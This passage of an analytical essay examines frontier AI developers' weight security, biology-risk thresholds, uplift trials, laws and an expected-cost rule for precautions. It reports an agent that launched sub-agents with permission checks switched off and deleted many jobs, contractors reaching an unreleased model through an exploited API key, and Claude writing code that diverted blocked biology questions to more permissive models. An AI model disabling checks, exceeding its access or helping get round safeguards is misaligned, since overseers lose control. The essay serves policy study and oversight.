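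Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors assigned to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the contractors' 378. They found a few conversations with information that could be used for either harmless or harmful purposes, but no clear misuse.

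Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were too short to provide the long, repeated help that worries it most. This conclusion is plausible, but it depends on a search by one of Anthropic's own models, and the public accounts do not report how many dangerous conversations such a search would miss.

Anthropic now also thinks it more likely that it has "other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms, and it has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that the likelihood of similar mistakes was the main worry. He still counted the report in Anthropic's favour because the company had disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself.

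The same platforms produced a second failure. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The model was running without classifier guards against biological misuse. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Tom's Hardware had described a group that got into Mythos by guessing its online location from naming patterns exposed in a hack of the recruitment firm Mercor. That may be the same incident, but nobody has confirmed it.

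Nobody took model weights, but that doesn't show that the weight controls work. The contractors used a model through an interface that returns text, not weights, so they never tested two-party approval or the limits on outgoing data. They did test Anthropic's ability to notice unauthorised access to one of its most capable models, and the company learned of that access from a tip.

In another incident, closer to the sensitive systems, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent made an honest mistake but cannot confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have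 blocked the bypass, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

These three monitoring failures happened at the company that discloses the most. They do not establish that its weight security is worse than OpenAI's, because OpenAI has published nothing comparable. A company that looks hard for gaps and reports them will have a longer public list of failures than one that does neither.

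### What the laws require

Until recently, all of this was voluntary. Anthropic handles its legal duties in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its transparency page lists both (Anthropic, 2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so developers choose their own measures. Because the state can fine them for departing from what they published, a vague framework carries less risk of a fine than a precise one. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but they need not commission an audit.

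SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft with no known victims may therefore have no duty to report it under this requirement, although this is when a warning would do the most good.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

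The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, asks them to set a security goal that names the attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. Anthropic's ASL-3 list already names the attackers it is meant to stop, but OpenAI's public description of its High controls does not. Signatories also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

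Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, when Opus 4 will have been out for more than two and a half years. They will show more about weight security if auditors test the controls, including the exceptions that companies now redact, instead of only comparing a company's documents with its framework.

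## Revisiting the decision as evidence and models change

Anthropic had left open whether it would later lift the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4. Its public log of policy updates, last changed in May 2026, lists no removal of the protections from that or any other model. Anthropic instead made ASL-3 the default for every model about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable. It still did not know whether any of them needed the protections, and wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that its protected models "potentially do meet" the threshold for known weapons, but that it had "high uncertainty" about this.

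### How ASL-3 became the default

By February 2026, Anthropic was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, stayed at ASL-2 with Sonnet 4 and older models. To place a new model, Anthropic compares its scores on automated tests with those of earlier models. If the new model's general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, it gets ASL-3. Anthropic reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it still has to choose between the two levels.

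Anthropic therefore had no new trial of novices for its protected models. In its February summary of the evidence on Opus 4.6, it reused the result for Opus 4, a plan-writing score 2.53 times the control group's. Reusing the result saves money, and it is reasonable to assume that a stronger model helps at least as much as a weaker one. But Anthropic had stopped running the one kind of test on its protected models that might have led it to withdraw ASL-3. A company that runs such trials only on its weaker models will never find out that it has overprotected a stronger one.

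The automated scores had meanwhile risen.

| Test | Opus 4, May 2025 | Best ASL-3 score, February 2026 | Best ASL-2 score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 (above 80% rules in) | 83% | 89% (Sonnet 4.5) | 76% (Haiku 4.5) |
| Long virology task 2 (above 80% rules in) | 72% | 91% (Opus 4.6) | 63.5% (Sonnet 4) |
| Virology troubleshooting (expert average 22.1%) | Above the line | 48.3% | 39.7% (Sonnet 3.7) |
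| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Human level on three | Above human level on four | Below human level on all four |

Anthropic's protected models had now passed the rule-in line on both long virology tasks, but Anthropic still did not conclude that they had crossed the threshold. It remained unsure how skilled a real attacker would be, how much practical laboratory skill matters, and how well the tests represent the dangerous tasks.

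The default leaves room for error with Haiku 4.5, which scored 76% on the first virology task, four points below the rule-in threshold and seven below Opus 4. Anthropic believes its ASL-2 models would add little risk even if an attacker had full access to them, which is the right test for stolen weights. But for Haiku 4.5, that judgement rests on a score in the range that Anthropic had once set aside for further evaluation.

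### The same doubt at the next threshold

In spring 2026 Anthropic moved from doubt about whether its models could meaningfully help with known weapons towards a finding that they could. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, describes the threshold as "likely crossed" because the model could give specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. In the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, its new name for meaningful help with known weapons.

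The open question became whether a model crossed CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes this as a model that could replace one of the world's few hundred top specialists on a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic narrowed the threshold in May 2026. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

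The evidence for ruling out dangerous capability had been weakening for some time. Opus 4 had stayed clearly below the rule-out line on four of six computational biology tasks, but in February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had passed that line on all six and the upper line on three. It also beat the human expert average on a set of biology data-analysis problems. Anthropic's case for ruling out the danger relied mainly on trials with people. PhD scientists who used the model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus averaged 5.6 critical errors, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic considers enough to rule it out.

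This dependence on human trials has continued. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, Anthropic's case rested mostly on the model's poor strategic judgement and ideas when working with experts and non-experts. The newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic has the same problem outside biology. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic says of an unreleased internal model that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". It therefore has to rely on slower and more subjective tests.

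Anthropic responded to the new doubt mainly by restricting use. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to Opus 5, a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that tests showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities not available elsewhere. Anthropic then rewrote its classifier's rules, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. This cut the number of biology questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

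This partial step down was well founded, because Anthropic knew that the original filter blocked many harmless questions. It is the closest Anthropic has come to withdrawing a precaution. It also shows why precautions against misuse are easier to revisit than precautions against theft. A developer can count the harmless questions that a filter blocks, change the filter, and restore it if something goes wrong. The developer has no such count for weight security, and relaxing it for a month could allow a theft that nobody can reverse.

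Anthropic did not raise the security of the weights in the same way. In his commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi notes that Anthropic still protects its weights to the ASL-3 standard, which does not cover state attackers that target the company. He objects that the theft of Model 2, Anthropic's strongest internal model, would be extremely bad. This objection is especially strong for biology. ASL-3 was a reasonable match for uncertainty about whether models could help novices, but the new uncertainty is about well-resourced teams, and some of the groups most likely to fund such a team are attackers the standard does not cover.

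Stolen weights may also be more dangerous than the test scores indicate. Anthropic removes some material from its training data to limit what its models know about dangerous biology, and acknowledges that this lowered Opus 4.6's scores somewhat. It considers it plausible that a sophisticated thief could undo the removal with further training. A developer that uses such scores to rule out dangerous capability is therefore relying partly on a safeguard that a thief might be able to remove.

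In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk from biological and chemical weapons low but not negligible. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its models might give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but still fell short of the narrowed CB-2 threshold. Anthropic had dropped its rule for doubtful cases in February, so this doubt did not automatically change the security of the weights.

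### OpenAI and the move to cybersecurity

OpenAI has kept its High classification in biology for later models. In cybersecurity, it was at first unsure whether its Astra model had dangerous cyber capabilities, and later confirmed that it did. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August 2026, while it was still unsure.

OpenAI settled its doubt about Astra within weeks, while doubt about Opus 4 had by then lasted more than a year. This is partly because hacking is easier to test than help with laboratory biology. Researchers can let a model attack practice systems, and it does the whole job by itself in hours or days. Testing whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory takes novices, equipment and months of work, and researchers still cannot test the real task. A developer that takes a precaution because of doubt about hacking can therefore expect a finding to settle the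 question fairly soon, but it should plan for a precaution in biology to last.

### What laboratory trials have found

Active Site's randomised trial is the best available attempt to settle the biological question. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main endpoint was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2% of the group with language models did (4 of 77), compared with 6.6% of the group without them (5 of 76).

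The difference is far from statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could have detected only a very large effect. A rough 95% range for the ratio between the two rates is 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with language models cutting a novice's chances to a fifth or nearly tripling them. The top of this range happens to match the limit of acceptable uplift that Anthropic had used in its own written trial. If the models really gave no help, a trial with the same endpoint would need about 210 people in each group to have a good chance of excluding an effect that large.

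The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the group without them. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

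The August Risk Report cites a study of 2025 models, probably this one, that found an uplift of 1.42 times. Thezvi does not find an uplift of that size very worrying, because AI will speed up nearly all intellectual work. He worries more about a speed-up of ten times or more, and most about people doing things they could not otherwise have done. The trial's main endpoint comes closer to measuring that than the 1.4 figure does, but so few people reached it that we can conclude little from the result.

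More than nine in ten novices failed with or without a language model, which supports the sceptics' view that practical skill is a real barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is good evidence that a determined person can learn practical skills without formal training, which a trial of ordinary volunteers over one summer may miss. But he made an explosive, not a virus, and because he succeeded without AI, his case cannot show how much AI would add.

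### Why the studies arrive too late

Anthropic voluntarily supported an extensive laboratory trial but found the results less useful than it had hoped. When it replaced its policy in February 2026, it wrote that the results "remain ambiguous", especially because such studies take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the studies end.

The novices in the Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, but the results came out in early 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the best score among its protected models on the second virology task had risen from 72% to 91%. A finding that mid-2025 models gave little help would not rule out dangerous capability in any of these newer models.

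The delay matters more when a study finds no danger. If a study finds that an old model helps novices substantially, the finding very probably holds for stronger successors, unless the developer has removed the relevant knowledge from them. But the developer learns little about its current models from a finding that the old one does not help. Slow studies can therefore confirm that a frontier model needs a precaution, but they can hardly ever justify lifting it. They could justify lifting it on the old model, but by then that model has fewer users and its weights are less worth stealing.

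A developer could shorten the delay by starting a trial before release with an early version of the model, or by keeping a laboratory and a pool of volunteers ready so that each new model needs only weeks of work. Both cost more than a single study. The delay Anthropic complains about is therefore partly due to how the industry has organised its trials, though some of it is unavoidable because cells take time to grow.

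### What misuse Anthropic has seen

Observed misuse is the other place to look for an answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

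| Case | Help the users got | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| A platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists | Editing help with research documents | Blocked the dangerous requests; the platform sent them to other companies' models |
| A researcher who exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks | Mostly clerical help with planning and data | Blocked the work on stronger models, leaving Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
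| One customer of an account that more than a dozen people shared | A complete grant application from Opus 5 in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Two researchers working on toxins, in separate cases | Help with computational design and progress reports | Did not block most of it, by design |

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the reselling platform returned within days. Claude wrote much of the code that diverted blocked questions to more permissive models, because the operator had described the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

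The users in all five cases were working scientists, not novices. Several had links to state programmes, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search would not turn up a lone amateur, so finding no novices is weak evidence about the threshold that led Anthropic to protect Opus 4. Anthropic reads the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its access controls, not that a biological threat is imminent.

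The second case does bear on how Anthropic sorts its models. Anthropic's classifiers pushed the researcher onto models it had left at ASL-2, and it estimates that these gave much less help than a stronger model would have. If that is right, the division between the levels worked as Anthropic intended. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the case is a poor test of what Sonnet 4 could do for a beginner, because the researcher already had a laboratory.

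All five cases show that state-backed scientists want these models enough to hide their identity and location, and that these scientists lose access to the strongest models when the classifiers work. Both facts make a copy of the weights more attractive to them. The cases contain no evidence about theft, because all five went through Anthropic's service.

Such users can also get part of a model's ability without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger model's answers. Since February 2026, Anthropic has disrupted unauthorised distillation campaigns by seven laboratories based in China. It has also found in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology even when the copied conversations contain little biology, and that the safeguards do not carry over. A developer that secures its weights but lets distillation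 continue therefore protects less than the ASL-3 Security Standard suggests.

### Evidence that would justify a change

In February, Anthropic said it would reconsider its view of the threat if there were a change in how long someone needs access to a model to benefit from it, how many potential attackers there are, or how complex it is to make a weapon. Such changes could raise or lower its assessment of the threat. The list below adds the results most directly relevant to the security of a model's weights.

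A developer could reasonably step down if it had all of the following:

- A laboratory trial of the same model, or a stronger one, with the safeguards removed. The trial should be large enough that even the top of the range for uplift falls below a limit set in advance. Written plans alone would not be enough.
- Tests that try to restore any knowledge the developer removed from the training data, since a thief could do the same.
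- No other reason to protect the weights. A model may need the same security because it is good at hacking or at AI research.

Freely downloadable models of equal ability would also weaken the case for protection, provided that researchers had first retrained them as a thief would.

Any of these would confirm the precaution and turn it into a finding:

- A laboratory trial in which novices with a model, even an older one, clearly did better than novices without it.
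- Consistent success by the model on complete tasks, together with a trial in which people could use its answers. Anthropic's models have met the first half of this on its virology tasks.
- A real attempt in which a model gave a novice help that they could not have found elsewhere.

A developer should step up when:

- It can no longer rule out the next threshold. For Anthropic, this means doubt about help for well-resourced teams, which it has acknowledged since the release of Fable 5.
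- Attackers outside the current standard have a use for the weights and have tried to get them.
- A penetration test or a real incident shows that someone within the standard's scope could have reached the weights.

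## Judging whether "cannot rule out" is a sound trigger

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI activated precautions because they could not rule out that their models had dangerous capabilities. More than a year later, neither company had determined whether the first models it protected had them. Acting under such uncertainty makes sense if a needless precaution does less harm than a late one. That depends on how likely theft is, what a thief could do with the model, and which models anyone can already download for free.

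### Why waiting for proof can be too late

Protecting a model that turns out to be harmless costs a developer money and slows its researchers, but it can stop once better evidence arrives. If it leaves a dangerous model exposed, the weights may be stolen, and it cannot undo the theft. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces biology tasks for AI agents, recommends special care with openly released weights because of their "irrevocability and lack of access control", and stolen weights have the same two properties.

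Security also takes time to build. Anthropic published plans for stronger weight security in October 2024 and activated the ASL-3 Security Standard seven months later, with some controls still incomplete. If it had waited for proof that Opus 4 had dangerous capabilities before starting this work, the weights would have stayed under the old controls during the testing and the months of building that followed.

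Waiting to learn more is a weak reason to delay securing the weights, because a laboratory trial runs just as well while they are secure. People often delay investments for this reason when they could not recover the money, but a developer that secures its weights first loses only what it spends on security.

Another reason, which Anthropic gives in its February 2026 Risk Report, is that rare catastrophes offer few early warnings. Anthropic argues that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, giving the authorities chances to notice, while a single release of a pathogen could be enough. The case for acting on doubt is therefore stronger for biology than for chemistry, although the weapons threshold covers both.

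### An expected-cost rule

A developer can weigh the two mistakes by comparing the expected loss that stronger security prevents in a year with what the security costs in that year. It should activate the standard when

p × h × r × u × L > C

where

- p is the chance that the model is dangerous, meaning that it has crossed the capability threshold;
- h is the chance that somebody steals the weights during the year under the existing security;
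- r is the share of those thefts that the stronger security would prevent;
- u is the amount by which one theft of a dangerous model raises the chance of a catastrophe;
- L is the loss from the catastrophe, in money;
- C is the yearly cost of the stronger security, including the delay to research.

The rule sorts models into dangerous and harmless, though real models differ by degree. It also gives no extra weight to irreversible losses, so a developer especially concerned about those would activate the standards sooner.

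Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.2, h is 0.05, r is 0.5, u is 0.001 and L is $10 trillion. The chance of losing a dangerous model is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. The stronger security prevents half of that, or 0.5%. Multiplying by u gives a five-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, which is worth $50 million when the loss is $10 trillion. On these figures, the security is worth having if it costs less than $50 million a year.

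| Input changed (invented figures) | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the model is dangerous (0.2) | 0.05: $12.5 million | 0.5: $125 million |
| h, chance of theft (0.05) | 0.01: $10 million | 0.2: $200 million |
| r, share of thefts prevented (0.5) | 0.1: $10 million | 0.9: $90 million |
| u, added chance of catastrophe per theft (0.001) | 0.0001: $5 million | 0.01: $500 million |
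| L, loss ($10 trillion) | $1 trillion: $5 million | $30 trillion: $150 million |

The result is proportional to each input, so the inputs that could be furthest wrong matter most. Capability tests mainly inform p, which cannot exceed 1, so even proof of danger would only multiply the $50 million by five. The value of u could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the public tests provide much less evidence about it.

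Insisting on proof makes sense only if the security costs between $50 million and $250 million. If it costs less, the developer should act on a 20% chance of danger, and if it costs more, the developer should not buy it for this reason even when the danger is certain.

The rule also gives "cannot rule out" a definite meaning. If the security costs $20 million, it pays for itself once p, the chance of danger, is above 20/250, or 8%. The developer then has to ask whether its tests show that p is below 8%, which is much easier to answer than whether p is zero.

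### How realistic the inputs are

The assumed loss of $10 trillion is reasonable for a pandemic. Anthropic's February report cites estimates that COVID-19 had cost the world $13.8 trillion in output by 2024, and that it did about $16 trillion of harm to the United States alone, counting lives and health. Jared Kaplan made the same comparison in his interview with Perrigo, contrasting terrorist attacks that might kill 10 or 100 people with a virus that had killed millions. The case depends on events of that size. If the worst plausible outcome were an attack that cost $1 billion, by the same calculation the security would be worth $5,000 a year.

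There is almost no record from which to estimate the chance of theft. The one or two irreversible leaks that RAND cites involved models that Meta and Mistral had already shared with outsiders, so they are poor evidence about break-ins at a company that shares its weights only with its cloud hosts.

The best public estimate related to u comes from Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (GovAI, 2025). Righetti considers a future AI system that would enable another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack. Without safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti puts the increase at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion.

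The 1.0% estimate is very uncertain, and Righetti's 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Righetti's figure is for an AI system that any attacker could use, whereas a single group might steal the weights and keep them to itself. If one theft in ten led to a public release, a theft would add about $10 billion of expected loss in each following year. The invented figures for u and L also multiply to $10 billion. The match doesn't confirm them, because the one in ten is invented too, but it suggests that a value in the tens of millions of dollars is not absurd.

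Righetti's ten-point gain is also a standard for reading the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without language models. The group with models completed the whole workflow 1.4 percentage points less often, with a rough 95% range from 9 points less to 6 points more. That range excludes a ten-point gain. The chance that the models of mid-2025 were dangerous in Righetti's sense therefore looks lower now than it did when Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide. Neither company had this result at the time, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

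### When every model sets off the trigger

A trigger is useful partly because it distinguishes between models. If no capable model can pass the tests for ruling out a dangerous capability, a developer that announces "we cannot rule this out" tells the public nothing that distinguishes its model from other capable ones.

Imagine 100 new models, 20 of them dangerous, and tests that fail to clear 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones. The trigger fires for 19 dangerous models and 24 harmless ones. The chance that a model is dangerous, given that the trigger fired, is

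(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.44

Suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and that the trigger fires whenever tests fail to clear a model. If the tests fail to clear 19 of the dangerous models and 24 of the 80 harmless ones, a model that sets off the trigger has a 44% chance of being dangerous, up from 20% before testing. Of the 57 models that the tests clear, only one is dangerous, which is less than 2%. Now suppose that models improve until the same tests fail to clear 95% of the harmless models as well. The trigger then fires for 19 dangerous models and 76 harmless ones, so the chance of danger after firing is 20%. One of the five models that pass is dangerous, which is also 20%, so the test result no longer changes the chance that a model is dangerous.

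Question-based biology tests have come close to this point. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models on tests made by SecureBio. All 13 beat the human experts on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. On a DNA design task, 11 of the 13 solved every problem at least once in three attempts.

Developers interpret such scores very differently. Beam had the highest score of the 13 on the pathogen questions, and Reflection AI rated its effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited". SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every expert who took its virology test. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models should refuse dangerous biology requests, Google placed that model below its critical capability level but still applied precautionary mitigations. OpenAI continues to treat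 comparable models as High. The classification now depends on the companies' rules and habits rather than on the scores.

The precaution may still be justified. In the earlier example, a dangerous model justified spending up to $250 million on security, so a 20% chance of danger justifies spending up to $50 million. A developer that can secure its weights for $20 million should therefore do so, even if the tests can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. It will waste money securing many harmless models, though it would have wasted some even with better tests.

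The loss of information does more damage when security is expensive. If securing a model costs $80 million, a developer with working tests would protect the models that fail to clear, because each has a 44% chance of being dangerous and protecting it is worth $110 million. Once the tests stop separating models, every model appears to have a 20% chance of being dangerous, and protecting it is worth only $50 million. A developer that follows the rule then protects none of them, including the 19 dangerous ones that working tests would have caught. So saturated tests can lead to too little protection as well as too much.

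The 20% starting estimate should not stay fixed either. A saturated test provides no information about a new model, but the developer still knows that the model reasons better, uses tools better and impresses experts more than the last one did, and the estimate should rise with that evidence.

When a test stops working, developers can make a harder one or admit that the trigger has become a default. Anthropic chose the default when it applied ASL-3 to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, which is more honest than running tests whose outcome is already known. Outsiders then need another way to tell when a test has stopped working. SecureBio now publishes its scores for models from nine companies on a public dashboard, partly for this purpose.

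### The precautionary principle

No finite set of tests can completely rule out a danger, so the trigger seems to allow precautions against anything. Critics have long made the same complaint about the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental and health law that regulators should act against serious threats before the science is certain.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein separates weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. He accepts the weak version, which holds that a lack of certainty is no excuse for doing nothing about a serious threat. The strong version holds that regulators should prevent an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. Sunstein argues that this gives no guidance because precautions carry risks too, so applying it consistently would mean forbidding both the activity and the precaution. Strict rules for approving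 medicines, for example, protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from people who need them.

Anthropic's rule from 2024 to 2026 resembled the strong version, since the company had to either show that a model was safe or protect it. But Sunstein's argument applies only where the precaution itself creates serious risks, and weight security creates fewer than most precautions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that suppressing biological capability indiscriminately would give up progress on vaccines, diagnostics and outbreak detection. Classifier guards can have this effect when they block legitimate researchers. Securing the weights withholds nothing from customers, who still use the model through the company's service. It mainly harms the developer's own researchers, including safety researchers, and the harm grows if the developer moves to isolated networks.

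The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), using conditions he takes from John Rawls. He argues that people may reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safe option would give them, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. He also requires the threats to be realistic.

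Weight security fits much of this. The probabilities are unreliable, as Righetti's ranges show, and a pandemic is an unacceptable outcome. The trials with novices and the judgement of biosecurity experts make the threat realistic enough to consider, unlike the threat from language models in 2020. Whether developers would care little about what they give up depends on how burdensome the security is.

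Gardiner's reasoning nevertheless falls short of a full justification, because the worst case remains possible under the ASL-3 Security Standard. A state that targets the company, or an employee with access, could still take the weights. Someone who considers only worst cases therefore has no reason to prefer having the standard or not having it. The standard helps by making the worst case less likely, and a developer needs at least rough probabilities to judge whether that reduction is worth the cost. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider the costs.

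The complaint that anything can be "not ruled out" is fair when a trigger has no stated limit. It is much weaker when a developer says what chance of danger it would tolerate and shows that its tests cannot establish that the chance is below that level. Anthropic did something close to this for Opus 4 when it compared the uplift in its trial with a preset limit, though it never said how far below the limit the result had to be to rule out the danger.

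### Whether doubt about novices supports weight security

The doubt in 2025 was about novices, and Anthropic argued that they are far more likely to misuse a model through its public service than to steal it. A critic can therefore accept the argument for precaution and still conclude that it supports classifier guards and little else.

Anthropic believes that, without its guards, attackers could get sustained help relatively easily, because effective jailbreaks for unguarded models are widely known. If we replace the 0.05 chance of theft in the expected-cost rule with a 0.9 chance that a malicious novice gets such help, and keep the other invented figures, the guards might be worth $900 million a year, eighteen times as much as the weight security. A developer that can afford only one of them should build the guards.

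Better guards make stealing the weights more attractive, as Anthropic expects, so weight security matters more once the guards are in place.

Stolen weights also suit a long project better than a jailbreak does, because a thief can use the model every day. Anthropic had predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of none that had been public in the previous six months, although fixing the ones testers found privately took longer than it had hoped.

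Anthropic's list of less likely threats includes two that involve theft. In one, the attacker steals the weights for private use. In the other, a thief removes the safeguards and makes the model widely available, and somebody else uses it. The second matters more for a threshold about novices, because a novice could use a model that a more capable person stole. Anthropic considers it unlikely, partly because the thief would have to spread the model without the company noticing and shutting it down. The part about shutting it down is weak. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they are public. Anthropic might notice a leak within hours and still be unable to recall the copies.

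An attacker could also get around the guards without stealing the weights. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifier guards. It had exempted a few hundred other users, as well as government staff with security clearances. Stealing an exempt user's credential would probably be easier than stealing terabytes of weights, though Anthropic can cancel a credential.

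The thieves are probably not novices, and a model may help them in ways that a test on novices misses. Three of SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours talking with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They thought its refusals probably limited what novices could gain, but that experienced users might still benefit from its help with planning research. A skilled group that stole such a model and removed its refusals would get more help than either. The 2025 decisions therefore rested on uncertainty about how much models help novices, which is less relevant to weight security than uncertainty about how much they help trained people.

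Part of the answer to the critic is that the same security protects against every misuse of stolen weights, not just biological ones, so a developer should add up the benefits before comparing them with the cost. Suppose the security costs $40 million a year, and preventing theft is worth $25 million a year because of doubts about biology and another $30 million because of doubts about hacking. Neither doubt alone justifies the cost, but together they do. OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so the biological doubt no longer has to justify the whole cost at that company.

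### Open-weight models of similar ability

Preventing a theft would achieve very little if the thief could download an equally capable model for free. Open-weight models have improved fast enough to make this the most serious objection to the trigger. The u in the rule therefore has to be the stolen model's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what is already available.

The scores below are from SecureBio's text-only tests. SecureBio ran the two OpenAI models itself, and Reflection AI ran the open ones.

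| Test | Human experts | gpt-5-thinking, August 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.0% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 47.6% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

SecureBio has revised some of its question sets, and the two organisations used different graders for the specialist questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. Even so, by November 2026 anyone could download a model that did at least as well on all three tests as gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had treated as High and whose weights it had protected accordingly. On the text questions of SecureBio's virology test, the best of gpt-5-thinking's open-weight rivals, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

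Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's index of general capability. In October 2026, the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. The index has no separate figure for biology. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the general lag closer to eight months.

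Weight security is worth much less if an equally capable open model soon appears. Suppose a stolen model would otherwise stay useful to attackers for two years. If the open model appears after four months, the thief has an advantage for a sixth of that time, and the $50 million in the example falls to about $8 million. With a lag of eight months, it falls to about $17 million. Neither amount justifies security that costs $20 million.

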